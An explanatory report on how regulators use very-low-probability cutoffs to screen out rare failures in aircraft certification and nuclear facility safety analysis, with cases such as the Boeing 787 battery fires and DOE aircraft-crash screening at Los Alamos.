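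An aircraft designer who calls a catastrophic condition extremely improbable has already identified it, established that it would kill people and looked for the failures that could cause it. If the calculated probability is too high, the designer has to change the aircraft, for example by adding a second pump or a warning light. The main difference with a reactor cutoff is that, under the NRC's draft guide of 2026, an applicant could screen out an initiating event by its frequency alone, without working out what the event would do.

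One in a billion still works as a cutoff at the end of this process. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a set of rule changes published on 27 August, requires an aircraft to be able to keep flying and land safely after any combination of flight-control failures "not shown to be extremely improbable". This rule excludes jams, which have their own test. The aircraft does not have to survive a combination that the manufacturer has shown to be extremely improbable. Because the manufacturer has the burden of proof, a combination that nobody has analysed is not exempt.

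### How engineers calculate the average

Nobody can fly an aircraft long enough to observe a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. They choose an average flight for the aircraft type, calculate the probability of the failure condition on such a flight, average that probability over many flights, and divide by the length of the average flight in hours.

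Suppose two independent computers control the tail surfaces, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and losing both would be catastrophic. The crew checks before every flight that both are working. On a two-hour flight, each computer has a 2 in 100,000 chance of failing. The chance that both fail is the square of that, or 4 in 10 billion. Dividing by two hours gives 0.2 in a billion per flight hour, well within the limit.

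On a ten-hour flight, each computer has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Dividing by ten hours gives one in a billion per hour. That is five times the hourly figure for the same hardware on a two-hour flight, because a longer flight gives the second computer more time to fail after the first one has. If any one of several independent failures were enough to cause the condition, the hourly figure would hardly depend on flight length.

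Averaging across flights can hide the riskiest ones. The FAA gives the example of a fluid leak that becomes critical only on a longer-than-average flight, and tells applicants to use a better model in such cases. Designers must assume the longest flight and the longest diversion for twin-engine aircraft that fly routes far from any airport.

The FAA also makes an exception for failures that matter only in one phase of a flight, such as landing. The engineer calculates the probability per flight and divides it by one hour, however long the flight lasts. If the probability is 5 in a billion per flight, averaging it over a ten-hour flight would give 0.5 in a billion per hour, and the design would pass. Under the exception, the figure is 5 in a billion per hour, and the design fails.

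*Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, argues that this exception makes no sense. In its account, engineers divide by flight length to compare aircraft types fairly by the distance passengers travel, and it makes no difference to a passenger when in the flight the danger occurs. The FAA's method is stricter for long-haul aircraft because it does not average the risk of a landing over hours of uneventful cruising. The two sides disagree about whether the number should measure risk per hour of travel or risk each time an aircraft does something dangerous.

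### The faulty formula in Appendix F

MathPages makes a more serious criticism of Appendix F, the part of AC 25.1309-1B that explains the calculation. It concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen. A backup valve that seizes may go unnoticed until a mechanic tests it, and until then the aircraft flies without a working backup.

In the draft that the FAA published for comment in December 2022, an engineer would calculate the average by adding up the probability of the failure condition on each flight and dividing by the number of flights. MathPages reports that a commenter asked for worked examples. The FAA declined to add any, but it rewrote the averaging step after the comment period ended. The final version has a separate formula for cases in which nobody knows at the start of a flight whether the part is working. That formula uses the probability for one flight instead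 of the sum over all flights, and the final version doesn't specify which flight to use.

Suppose the valve has a one in a million chance of seizing on any flight, and mechanics test it every 1,000 flights. The chance that it has already seized rises from one in a million on the first flight to about one in 1,000 on the last, and averages about one in 2,000. The draft method gives one in 2,000. With the published formula, an engineer who picks the last flight divides one in 1,000 by 1,000 and gets one in a million, which is 500 times lower. That is roughly the chance that the valve seizes on a particular flight, but safety depends on the chance that it is out of action when the crew needs it.

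The complaint is correct, because the formula cannot be carried out as written. The practical effect may be small, since the text next to the formula still tells engineers to add up the flights and divide, and another part of Appendix F warns that the risk grows the longer a failure stays hidden. Manufacturers do not have to follow the circular, and MathPages suggests that they propose the older method, which EASA also uses. Still, an engineer checking a design against the one-in-a-billion limit should be able to rely on the official instructions.

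### No single failure may be catastrophic

In addition to the calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition, whatever its probability. Even if a manufacturer has excellent evidence that a valve fails once in 100 billion hours, it cannot let the safety of the aircraft depend on that valve alone. The designers must assume that the valve fails and show that the aircraft survives.

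The rule that no foreseeable single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe is older than the one-in-a-billion threshold. The first Concorde standard set no probability for an individual catastrophic condition because British regulators held to that rule. The rule protects against the most obvious weakness of a numerical limit, which is that a failure rate may turn out to be wrong.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. If two pumps each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing on a flight, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10 billion. But if a fluid leak that disables both pumps happens on one flight in 10 million, the chance of losing both is about a thousand times higher. Designers therefore have to look for shared causes such as fires, burst tyres, faulty software and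 mistakes by mechanics.

As an exception, designers may treat a failure as not foreseeable if any experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that it will not happen and the FAA agrees. They cannot use a probability calculation to make the case. Like the Atomic Energy Commission's judgements about "credible" accidents, the exception depends on what experts can imagine, but it covers one failure mode at a time rather than a whole class of accidents.

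Some dangers fall outside both the numerical limit and the single-failure rule. Engine parts that burst through their casing, debris from propellers and certain control jams have separate rules. Much of the emergency evacuation equipment does too, because the FAA found that evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probabilities. The FAA still regulates this equipment by requiring particular design features or reliability tests.

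### Limits on hidden failures

Before the 2024 rule, a manufacturer could meet the one-in-a-billion limit with an aircraft that spent long periods one failure away from disaster. A backup could be not working for months if the main system was reliable enough to keep the combined probability low. The FAA acknowledged that accidents and incidents had resulted partly from weak standards for hidden failures.

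The new rule took effect on 26 September 2024. It requires designers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, and otherwise to minimize how long those failures can stay hidden. This requirement does not apply if the aircraft would meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions with the hidden failure already present.

There are stricter requirements where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

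- adding further protection is impractical;
- once a hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour;
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one further failure have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000.

The limit of one in a billion still applies to the main system failing while the backup is out of action. If the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of being unavailable, the main system must fail no more than about once in a million hours.

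In an example from the FAA's guidance, a hidden fault arises at a rate of 4 in a million per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. A second failure, which would combine with the fault to cause a catastrophe, has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million on a flight of two and a half hours. The probability of both is one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per hour. This combination would pass the old numerical test, but it fails the new rule because the hidden fault is too likely. Checking every 250 hours would reduce the fault's maximum probability to 1 in 1,000.

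The FAA originally proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit to all significant hidden failures, except where this was impractical. Manufacturers and foreign regulators asked for closer agreement with EASA's rules, and the electronics maker Garmin warned that the limit could be burdensome for combinations of many failures. The FAA kept the limit as a requirement only for the two-failure cases. For the others, meeting it is one accepted way to show that the designers have minimised the risk.

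### Where an event can still drop out

Analysts are not allowed to leave a catastrophic condition out of the assessment merely because someone guesses that it is rare, but the condition or some of its causes may still be missing.

The functional hazard assessment depends on people thinking of the ways a system could go wrong. Engineers also study how individual components fail, but the FAA notes that these studies typically cover only the main failure modes. An obscure failure, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats a monitoring device, might get past protections that otherwise work. The assessment does not cover sabotage.

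The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew or mechanic will make a mistake. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, the analyst may treat a correct response as certain. The manufacturer must first consult pilots and other specialists, and sometimes run simulator tests. Even so, a misleading indicator can cause trained people to make mistakes, as it did at Three Mile Island.

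Assumptions can also become outdated. Vincent wrote in 2021 that the industry had no systematic process for checking them over the working life of an aircraft type, although engineers may revisit them after an accident. He argued for a permanent process that uses the large amounts of data that modern aircraft record.

### The Boeing 787 battery

In January 2013, two Boeing 787s had battery failures nine days apart. On 7 January, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic opened an equipment bay and found heavy smoke and two flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power when the main engines are off. On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787, the same model of battery as the one in Boston, failed in flight over Japan, and the pilots made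 an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US fleet the same day.

*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares these events with Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent, or release gas and smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. Cells vented in both incidents, before the worldwide fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

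At the predicted rate, 0.005 events would be expected in 52,000 hours, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 74,000. Two events occurred, a rate of about one in 26,000 hours, which is nearly 400 times the prediction. That is enough to reject the predicted rate, though two events are too few to establish the true one.

Boeing's hazard assessment classified battery venting with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion, and venting without fire as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million. But Boeing wrongly concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it added protection to make overcharging extremely improbable. It recognised that a short circuit inside a cell could cause venting, but mistakenly assumed that the damage would stay within that cell and produce only smoke, which the ventilation system could remove.

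In Boston, one cell short-circuited and overheated uncontrollably (thermal runaway), and the heat spread to the other seven. The NTSB found that Boeing had not analysed this possibility in its assessment.

The evidence for both parts of the assessment was thin. The predicted rate came from about 14,000 industrial cells made by GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, none of which had failed. GS Yuasa estimated the rate statistically from this record, but the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing how the industrial cells were used with the conditions the batteries would face on an aircraft.

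The belief that overheating would not spread came mainly from one test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a pre-production battery to create a short circuit. Smoke came out, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. GS Yuasa ran the test at about 10 to 15°C, the normal temperature of the equipment bay, although the battery was approved for use up to 70°C. The test battery also lacked the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft.

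After the incidents, NTSB and the testing company UL repeated the nail test at 70°C, and the overheating spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests. The overheating spread in the two that reproduced the aircraft's electrical connections, one of them at only 30°C, but not in the third, where the battery was not grounded.

The FAA had already warned in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were much more susceptible than older types to internal failures that lead to thermal runaway. A development battery caught fire during charging that November, possibly after an internal short circuit. In July 2009, a cell vented during a test of the electrical system, and Boeing and its suppliers attributed the venting to an internal short circuit. The overheating did not spread that time, which may have seemed to support Boeing's assumption, but the NTSB cautioned that the test was not designed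 to examine whether overheating would spread.

The rule against single failures did not expose the problem either. Boeing's assessment found no single battery failure that would be catastrophic, yet one short circuit led to the kind of event that Boeing had classified as catastrophic. The rule applies regardless of a failure's probability, but analysts still have to know what the failure will lead to.

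The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this during certification, according to the finding of probable cause quoted by FlightGlobal. In March 2014, the FAA and Boeing concluded in a joint review that the 787 as a whole was soundly designed and met its intended level of safety.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The FAA addressed the recommendation in the 2024 circular. A manufacturer that cannot validate a critical assumption should make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong.

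Boeing had already taken the more cautious approach when it redesigned the battery in 2013. It added insulation between the cells to stop overheating from spreading. It also put the whole battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside, so that heat and smoke would leave the aircraft even if every cell overheated.

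## Events dismissed as "incredible"

Safety analysts at US government laboratories have often called an accident "incredible" if they expect it to happen less than once in a million years. They may never have estimated the accident's consequences, unlike aircraft designers who call a failure "extremely improbable."

### The label at an accelerator laboratory

The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) in California is a particle physics laboratory funded by the Department of Energy. In an April 1996 safety document, SLAC (1996) sorted accidents into five bands by yearly probability. The second rarest band, from one in 10,000 to one in a million, contained the "maximal credible accidents", an echo of the Atomic Energy Commission's old phrase. SLAC labelled anything rarer than one in a million "Incredible" and left it out of the accident analysis.

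For the other four bands, SLAC combined probability with four levels of consequence in a matrix that gave each accident a risk rating. The matrix had no column for incredible events, so an accident that might kill people outside the site got no rating if its estimated probability was below one in a million.

SLAC defined an incredible event as one so improbable that "a reasonable scenario is not conceivable". This confuses rarity with impossibility. An analyst can't estimate the frequency of an accident without describing it, so any event with a calculated frequency of one in two million is conceivable. The confusion may do little harm at an accelerator, because the beam stops when the power goes off, but the same label is riskier at a building that stores plutonium.

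### Where the one-in-a-million line comes from

DOE's 1996 standard on aircraft crashes, DOE-STD-3014, cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the NRC and the American National Standards Institute as precedents for its cutoff. DOE acknowledges that no screening value is universally accepted and adds that only the FDA and EPA had tried to codify a number for "incredible".

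Those two precedents are weak. Both the FDA's and EPA's figures were for cancer, not accidents. EPA's comes from its 1990 plan for cleaning up contaminated land, where one in a million is a person's lifetime risk of cancer from the contamination, not a yearly accident frequency, as DOE describes it. EPA uses that figure as a starting point for setting clean-up goals and can accept a risk up to 100 times higher.

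The NRC precedent is closer because it concerns accidents that people cause from outside a plant, including aircraft crashes. DOE followed it in its main standard for nuclear facilities other than reactors, where *Accident Analysis* (1994) has two cutoffs for such events, one in a million per year if the calculation is conservative and one in 10 million per year if it is realistic.

The two cutoffs can be equally strict. Suppose the realistic estimate for a crash is 3 in 10 million per year, and conservative assumptions raise it tenfold to 3 in a million. The crash stays in the analysis if each estimate is compared with its own cutoff. But an analyst who compares the realistic estimate with the cutoff for conservative estimates will drop it.

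The aircraft standard has only the higher cutoff. DOE justifies this by describing the method as conservative, but another part of the same standard, DOE's *Methodology for Impact Frequency Screening* (1996), calls the result a "reasonable point estimate". DOE also gives no figure for the uncertainty, although it acknowledges that the method relies on limited historical data and judgement. If the estimate is reasonable rather than conservative, one in 10 million would be the more consistent cutoff.

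### Which events the cutoff can exclude

DOE does not let analysts use one in a million as a general cutoff. Under its guidance for facilities other than reactors, how analysts treat a rare accident depends on where it begins.

| Origin of the accident | Frequency cutoff for the design basis | Examined beyond the design basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the facility | None fixed in advance | Yes, with no lower limit |
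| Nature, such as an earthquake | Set separately for each hazard | Yes, with no lower limit |
| Human activity outside | 1 in a million conservatively, or 1 in 10 million realistically | No |

For accidents that begin inside a facility, DOE's *Appendix A Evaluation Guideline* (1994) rejects a predetermined frequency cutoff such as one in a million. The analyst calculates the largest plausible dose to the public assuming no safety controls work, and that dose alone determines whether the facility needs its most stringent class of controls.

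Accidents beyond the design basis are analyzed in less detail. DOE's *Beyond Design Basis Accidents* (1994) gives the example of a release that passes through filters. If the filters would survive the design basis accident, the analyst also considers the same accident without them, to see roughly how much worse it would be. DOE sets no minimum frequency for this analysis but notes that very rare events yield little useful insight. It also expects a smaller increase in harm beyond the design basis than at a commercial reactor, which is a fair reason for a less detailed method.

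DOE excludes external accidents caused by people from even this lighter examination. A safety analysis can therefore omit an aircraft crash with an estimated frequency just below the cutoff, but might still include an equally rare explosion inside the building.

DOE revised the main standard in 2014. According to slides introducing the new version (DOE, 2015), the standard kept the cutoff of one in a million, "conservatively calculated", for external events caused by people. It let analysts leave accidents inside the facility out of the detailed analysis if they were "not plausible", which is a matter of judgement.

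### How the aircraft-crash standard works

An analyst who follows DOE-STD-3014 estimates how often aircraft will hit a facility by multiplying four factors:

F = N × P × f × A

N is the number of flights, takeoffs or landings per year, and P is the chance that any one of them ends in a crash. The factor f is the chance, per square mile, that a crashing aircraft comes down where the facility stands. A is the facility's effective target area in square miles. The analyst repeats the calculation for each type of aircraft and each phase of flight, then adds the results.

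For aircraft that are only passing over, DOE had already combined the first three factors into one number for each of its sites, in crashes per square mile per year, so the analyst multiplies that number by the target area, as in the ammonia tank example.

Heindel (1997), in *Frequency Estimates for Aircraft Crashes into Nuclear Facilities*, applied the method to 13 facilities at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. One was the CMR building, a large chemistry and metallurgy laboratory. Most of its risk came from "general aviation", which is mainly private flying in small aircraft. The calculation went as follows:

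1. The building is 660 feet long, 660 feet wide and 50 feet high, and covers about 0.016 square miles. Its target area is larger because a descending aircraft can strike a wall, clip a corner with a wing or skid into the building from outside. For a small aircraft with a 50-foot wingspan, the target area is 0.0339 square miles.
2. Small aircraft passing over Los Alamos crash at a rate of 2 in 10,000 per square mile per year. Multiplying by the target area gives 6.8 in a million per year.
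3. Small aircraft also make about 4,400 landings a year at the local airport. Two in 100,000 landings end in a crash, and the chance that such a crash falls at the building's location is 0.0015 per square mile. Multiplying these by the target area gives another 4.5 in a million.
4. Takeoffs, commercial flights and military flights add about 0.6 in a million, for a total of about 12 in a million per year.

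The total is 12 times the cutoff, so the crash stays in the analysis. Platfoot (2020) explains in *Overview of Potential Improvements to DOE-STD-3014* that analysts next consider whether each type of aircraft could penetrate the walls or make the building collapse, and they remove types that could not affect the hazardous material. If the remaining crashes are still frequent enough, the analysts estimate the release and the resulting doses.

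### Nine facilities cross the line

Before DOE issued the standard, Los Alamos used its own method, which DOE had never endorsed. That method put the crash frequency for every nuclear facility at the laboratory below one in a million per year, so analysts did not evaluate the consequences of a crash at any of them.

With the new method, Heindel found that nine of the 13 facilities were at or above the cutoff. The highest frequency was 120 in a million per year, or about one crash every 8,300 years. Heindel used the airport traffic figures and building dimensions from the earlier study, so the difference can't be explained by more air traffic or larger buildings.

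The old method based the risk from aircraft passing over on a building's distance from established airways, but pilots had begun to fly directly from point to point. Among other changes, DOE's method treats a crash by these aircraft as equally likely anywhere in the surrounding region. The old estimates had seemed a good reason to stop the analysis, and nobody had worked out what a crash would do in case they were wrong.

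### From 2.46 to 0.908 in a million

In July 2019, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that oversees safety at DOE's nuclear weapons sites, examined how contractors were using DOE Standard 3014. Their *Review of DOE Standard 3014* (2019) found that contractors' practice ranged from following the standard word for word to ignoring it completely.

One of the cases was a newer facility at Los Alamos that stores transuranic waste, which is contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. It has several storage buildings less than 50 feet apart. In 2016 the contractor, Los Alamos National Security, estimated the crash frequency for a group of these buildings at 2.46 in a million per year, more than twice the cutoff. It then made two kinds of reduction:

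- It cut the target area by about 39% to allow for space that contained no radioactive material. If the frequency fell in proportion, this would have left about 1.5 in a million, still above the cutoff.
- It took credit for retaining walls and vehicle barriers that might stop an aircraft. This brought the estimate down to 0.908 in a million, and the crash dropped below the cutoff.

Both adjustments have a physical basis: an aircraft that hits an empty corner may cause no release, and a wall can stop a skidding wreck. DOE-STD-3014 allows analysts to shrink the target when the areas that matter are "small fractions" of the facility, but it does not define a small fraction. DNFSB staff considered the contractor's reading highly favourable and noted that the contractor had given no technical basis for the size and position of the empty spaces relative to a crashing aircraft's path. For the walls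 and barriers, the contractor averaged the results for different sides of the building instead of using the worst side.

To be cautious, the contractor rounded its estimate of how many buildings an aircraft could damage from two up to three. But it based the estimate on a 5,000-pound general aviation aircraft because that was the kind most likely to crash there. A larger aircraft could probably have damaged more buildings, which would have increased the target area and the frequency.

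The final estimate was only 9% below the cutoff, a small margin for a method with no stated uncertainty. The contractor had also made the calculation less pessimistic while keeping the cutoff meant for pessimistic calculations. Even the original estimate was only about one crash at the facility in 400,000 years, but that was high enough to require more analysis, and the adjustments removed that requirement.

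### Old flight data at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes and stores uranium components for nuclear weapons. In 1999 Lockheed Martin, its contractor at the time, prepared a general crash analysis for buildings of various sizes. Twenty years later, analysts at Y-12 were still using it to look up a crash frequency for each building.

Assessing the aircraft crash frequency for each building separately overlooks that some buildings at Y-12 are next to each other, so one aircraft could damage several. The chance of hitting some nuclear building is also higher than the chance of hitting any particular one. DNFSB staff suggested adding the frequencies of buildings that share a safety analysis, since two frequencies below the cutoff can add up to reach it.

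The flight data were also old. Traffic at the nearby Knoxville airport had grown from 73,000 takeoffs and landings in 1999 to an average of 106,000 a year between 2008 and 2017. If all of a building's crash risk came from that airport, an estimate of 0.7 in a million would have risen to just over one in a million. In 2017, Tennessee set aside $15 million for a new airport in Oak Ridge.

Contractors must update their safety documents every year, but DOE-STD-3014 does not require them to check whether the flight data are still accurate. DNFSB staff recommended redoing the crash analysis at least every ten years. They also wanted DOE to consider the risk over a facility's whole life. A building whose yearly risk is at the cutoff has a one in 20,000 chance of being hit over 50 years of use.

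Annual averages can also miss short periods of intense flying. During a large wildfire, aircraft may make many low flights near a nuclear site, often without direction from air traffic control. The national crash statistics include past firefighting accidents but spread them over the whole country, so they understate the risk at a site where large fires are common.

### Old data can also overstate the risk

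Outdated figures can also make a crash look more likely than it is. Platfoot compared the standard's general aviation figures with newer ones and found that landings nationwide had fallen by about 32%, and the accident rate had fallen from 8.21 to 5.67 per 100,000 flight hours. The accident rate had risen slightly for air taxis and fallen by more than 40% for airlines.

Joseph (2020), in *Update on Aircraft Impact Analysis Using FAA Radar Data*, used radar records to measure how much time aircraft spent over Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a few miles from Y-12. Joseph multiplied the flight hours per square mile by the national rate of fatal general aviation crashes and got about 0.00007 crashes per square mile per year. The standard's figure for the laboratory is 0.002, nearly 30 times higher.

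Part of the gap comes from counting only fatal crashes. The radar study also gives the national rate for all general aviation accidents, which was about five and a half times the fatal rate over the same years. For the facility in Joseph's example, with a target area of 0.00375 square miles, the choice of data determines whether a crash passes the screen.

| Source of the crash rate | Crashes per square mile per year | Frequency at the facility, per year |
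|---|---|---|
| DOE's 1996 standard | 2 in 1,000 | 7.5 in a million |
| Radar data, all accidents | About 4 in 10,000 | About 1.4 in a million |
| Radar data, fatal crashes only | About 7 in 100,000 | About 0.3 in a million |

Counting all accidents overstates the risk because many are minor runway mishaps, but counting only fatal ones probably understates it, since a pilot can survive a crash that damages a building. The radar data are clearly better than regional averages from the 1990s, and they may well show that DOE has been asking some sites to analyse crashes rarer than the cutoff. But analysts would need to decide which accidents count as crashes before using the data to exclude a crash from a safety analysis.

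### No revision by 2026

On 6 November 2019, DNFSB formally advised DOE to revise the standard. Four months later, DNFSB (2020) told the energy secretary that it knew of no plans to do so. DOE does not appear to have published a reply to the review.

In 2020, DOE planned to add a new method for aircraft accidents to its accident analysis handbook once the method was approved, and the Oak Ridge researchers were collecting radar data for other sites. Platfoot thought a proper revision would need a team like the one that wrote the original, with about 30 people from eight organisations.

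DOE reaffirmed DOE-STD-3014 in May 2006 without updating its crash statistics. A list of DOE standards that DNFSB (2026) published in February still gave that as the standard's latest date. In March, DNFSB (2026) asked DOE for a briefing on all active revisions to the standards it follows, because recent changes at the department had made it impossible to plan the year's reviews. In June, DOE (2026) was still citing the 2006 version in its answers to contractors' questions.

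### The repository rule: one in 100 million per year

Regulators set a much lower cutoff for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where DOE planned to bury spent reactor fuel. Under the NRC's Part 63, which follows an EPA standard, DOE's assessment of the repository must leave out events with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. DOE may also leave out a more likely event only if including it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

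The yearly cutoff is 100 times lower than the one for aircraft crashes, but a repository has to work for much longer than a building. EPA originally expressed the cutoff as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

| Cutoff | Period | Chance of an event at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million per year | 50 years | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 million per year | 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million per year | 1 million years | 1 in 100 |

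Measured over these periods, the repository rule is no stricter than the aircraft cutoff. In 2008 EPA extended the period for which DOE had to estimate doses to a million years but kept the yearly cutoff, so an event just below that cutoff now has almost a 1% chance of happening during the period assessed. DOE's estimates for the later period start from the events it included for the first 10,000 years, with specific requirements for earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and corrosion.

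The low cutoff kept at least one important event in the assessment. In its 2008 licence application, DOE estimated the chance that rising magma would cut through the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million per year. It therefore had to calculate how much radioactive material an eruption could release. With a cutoff of one in a million per year, DOE could have left this event out, because its estimated frequency was almost 60 times lower.

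### Incredibility of failure in Britain

British nuclear engineers use "incredible" for a different purpose, claiming "incredibility of failure" for a few components whose rupture no safety system could control. The main example is the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water. If it burst, water could escape faster than emergency pumps could replace it, and the force of the rupture might damage the containment building.

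No backup could cope with a burst vessel, so the operator has to argue that a sudden rupture is unlikely enough to discount in the safety case.

ONR's safety assessment principles call for an especially robust case here. The operator must show that the metal is as free of defects as possible and would tolerate any defects that remain, and must explain what it has done beyond normal engineering practice. Engineers commonly group the evidence under four headings:

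- **Design and manufacture.** The operator uses proven materials and methods and draws on experience with similar vessels.
- **Testing.** The manufacturer puts the finished vessel under more pressure than it will meet in service.
- **Failure analysis.** Engineers calculate how large a crack would have to be to cause a rupture.
- **Forewarning.** Inspections, leak detection and samples of the vessel's steel kept inside the reactor should reveal deterioration before it becomes dangerous.

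In an invented example, engineers calculate that a crack in one weld would become dangerous at a depth of 40 millimetres. Trials on test blocks show that inspectors reliably find any crack deeper than 15 millimetres, and a crack of that size would grow by at most 3 millimetres before the next inspection. A missed crack should therefore be no deeper than 18 millimetres at the next inspection, less than half the dangerous depth.

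A British operator who calls a vessel failure incredible has to produce more evidence than for an ordinary component and keep inspecting the vessel while it is in use. An estimated frequency alone would not be enough. The practice at SLAC is almost the opposite, because an American analyst could call an event incredible and do no further analysis.

The British approach costs more and suits only a small number of components. It also relies on the evidence being right, and the four kinds of evidence are not fully independent. If the steel is more brittle than the engineers believe, a crack smaller than they calculated could be dangerous, and an inspection that seemed to have a comfortable margin could miss it.

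## What is lost when many small contributions are dropped

Analysts usually compare each event with the cutoff separately. Each event they drop may be negligible, but a cutoff applied this way doesn't limit how many events they drop or how much risk those events carry together. The omitted risk can be large if an analyst has divided a hazard into many small parts, or if the rarest events cause much of the harm.

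### Dividing an event changes the result

DNFSB staff give the example of a nuclear facility with two buildings, each with an aircraft crash frequency of 5 in 10 million per year. If the analyst screens each building alone, both fall below DOE's cutoff of one in a million per year. For the same buildings and air traffic, the frequency of a crash into either building is the sum, one in a million per year, which reaches the cutoff.

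Simple addition assumes that one crash cannot hit both buildings. If they stand close together, the sum counts some crashes twice, but those crashes also do more damage. DNFSB staff found that some contractors, including at Los Alamos, had counted only the buildings that a single aircraft could damage. This leaves out the rest of the facility, which another crash could hit.

An analyst can also divide an event by what it damages. When a power station's steam turbine breaks apart, it can throw heavy metal fragments a long way. This happened at Hinkley Point A in England in 1969, and in 1989 a turbine failure started a fire that permanently closed the Vandellòs 1 reactor in Spain. The NRC puts the frequency of turbine failure at about one in 10,000 per year. Suppose fragments could reach 20 buildings, and each building has a one in 200 chance of being hit when the turbine fails. The frequency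 for each building is then 5 in 10 million per year, so a cutoff of one in a million per year would drop all 20 from the analysis, even though their frequencies add up to one in 100,000 per year.

Macleod and Thompson, inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warn in *Limitations and Uncertainties in the Analysis of Major External and Internal Hazards* (2015) that estimates of how often turbine fragments would strike particular buildings can be falsely reassuring. They want operators to treat the turbine's disintegration as the fault, then work out what it could damage.

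The effect of dropping small contributions grows with the number of events, the life of the plant and the size of the fleet. In an invented example, a plant has 1,000 possible accidents, each with a frequency of one in 10 million per year, which is a tenth of the usual cutoff.

| What the analyst counts | Expected accidents |
|---|---|
| One type of accident, one plant, one year | 1 in 10 million |
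| All 1,000 types, one plant, one year | 1 in 10,000 |
| All 1,000 types, one plant, 60 years | 6 in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 types, 400 plants, 60 years | 2.4 |

With 2.4 accidents expected, the chance of at least one is about 91%. Most events that analysts drop are probably much rarer than the cutoff, so a real total could be far smaller than 2.4, but nobody can know that without adding up their frequencies.

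Adding up every contribution can still underestimate the risk. Macleod and Thompson point out that the risk at a site with several facilities can be greater than the sum of the facilities' separate risks. One flood can reach all of them, and a plant may rely on a neighbour's pumps that the same flood has disabled.

### Truncation inside a PRA

Even after analysts keep an event in a PRA, they may drop parts of it when a computer calculates the total. They start with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a larger failure. Software then turns the tree into a list of minimal cut sets. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) describes this list as an approximate solution to the tree.

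A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any one of those failures would prevent the accident. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one power supply that both need. The minimal cut sets are "both pumps fail" and "the power supply fails". "The power supply and one pump fail" is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because losing power is enough by itself. If each pump independently fails one time in 1,000 and the power supply one time in 100,000, the two minimal cut sets have probabilities of 1 in a million and 10 in a million, so the system fails about 11 times in a million.

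Real models are much larger. *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees* (Modarres and Dezfuli, 1984) described nuclear plant fault trees with more than 1,000 basic events, such as a valve failing to open. A thousand basic events can form about 166 million sets of three. Only some of these would cause an accident, but there can still be too many for a computer to list. Analysts therefore set a truncation limit, and the software discards every cut set below it.

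Truncation always leaves a list of cut sets incomplete, so analysts need to know how much they have lost. The NRC's December 2020 guide to the acceptability of probabilistic risk assessments, *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, calls for a cutoff low enough that lowering it further would leave the results stable.

| Truncation limit, per year | Calculated core damage frequency, per year | Increase from the previous row |
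|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 2.00 in a million | |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2.60 in a million | 30% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 2.80 in a million | 8% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.83 in a million | 1% |

An analyst who stopped at the first row would miss almost 30% of the total in the last row. At the third row the loss is about 1%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a PRA. Truncation is safer than screening at the start of an analysis because the analyst can lower the limit and run the model again, whereas an event screened out early may have no model to run.

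### When a stable total is wrong

The calculated total can stop changing as an analyst lowers the cutoff, even when most of the risk is still missing. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy imagine a model with 1,000 cut sets at one in a billion each and a million more at one in 100 billion each. The first group adds up to one in a million and the second to 10 in a million. Lowering the cutoff from one in a billion to one in 10 billion adds no cut sets, so the total seems stable. Lowering it to one in 100 billion makes the total 11 times larger. Real cut sets are usually spread more evenly, so a gap this wide is unlikely, but an analyst can guard against it by lowering the cutoff in several steps.

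Epstein and Rauzy also compared the usual methods with an exact calculation without truncation, on a nuclear model with 181 event sequences. The usual methods gave wrong results for a significant proportion of the sequences. Truncation was only one possible cause, because software also commonly adds the cut sets' probabilities as if no two could occur together, which makes the total too high. For a system that fails if any three of six parts fail, each with a 10% chance of failing, adding gives 2% instead of the exact 1.6%. The paper dates from the mid-2000s and covers one model, so it shows that serious errors are possible but not how common they are now.

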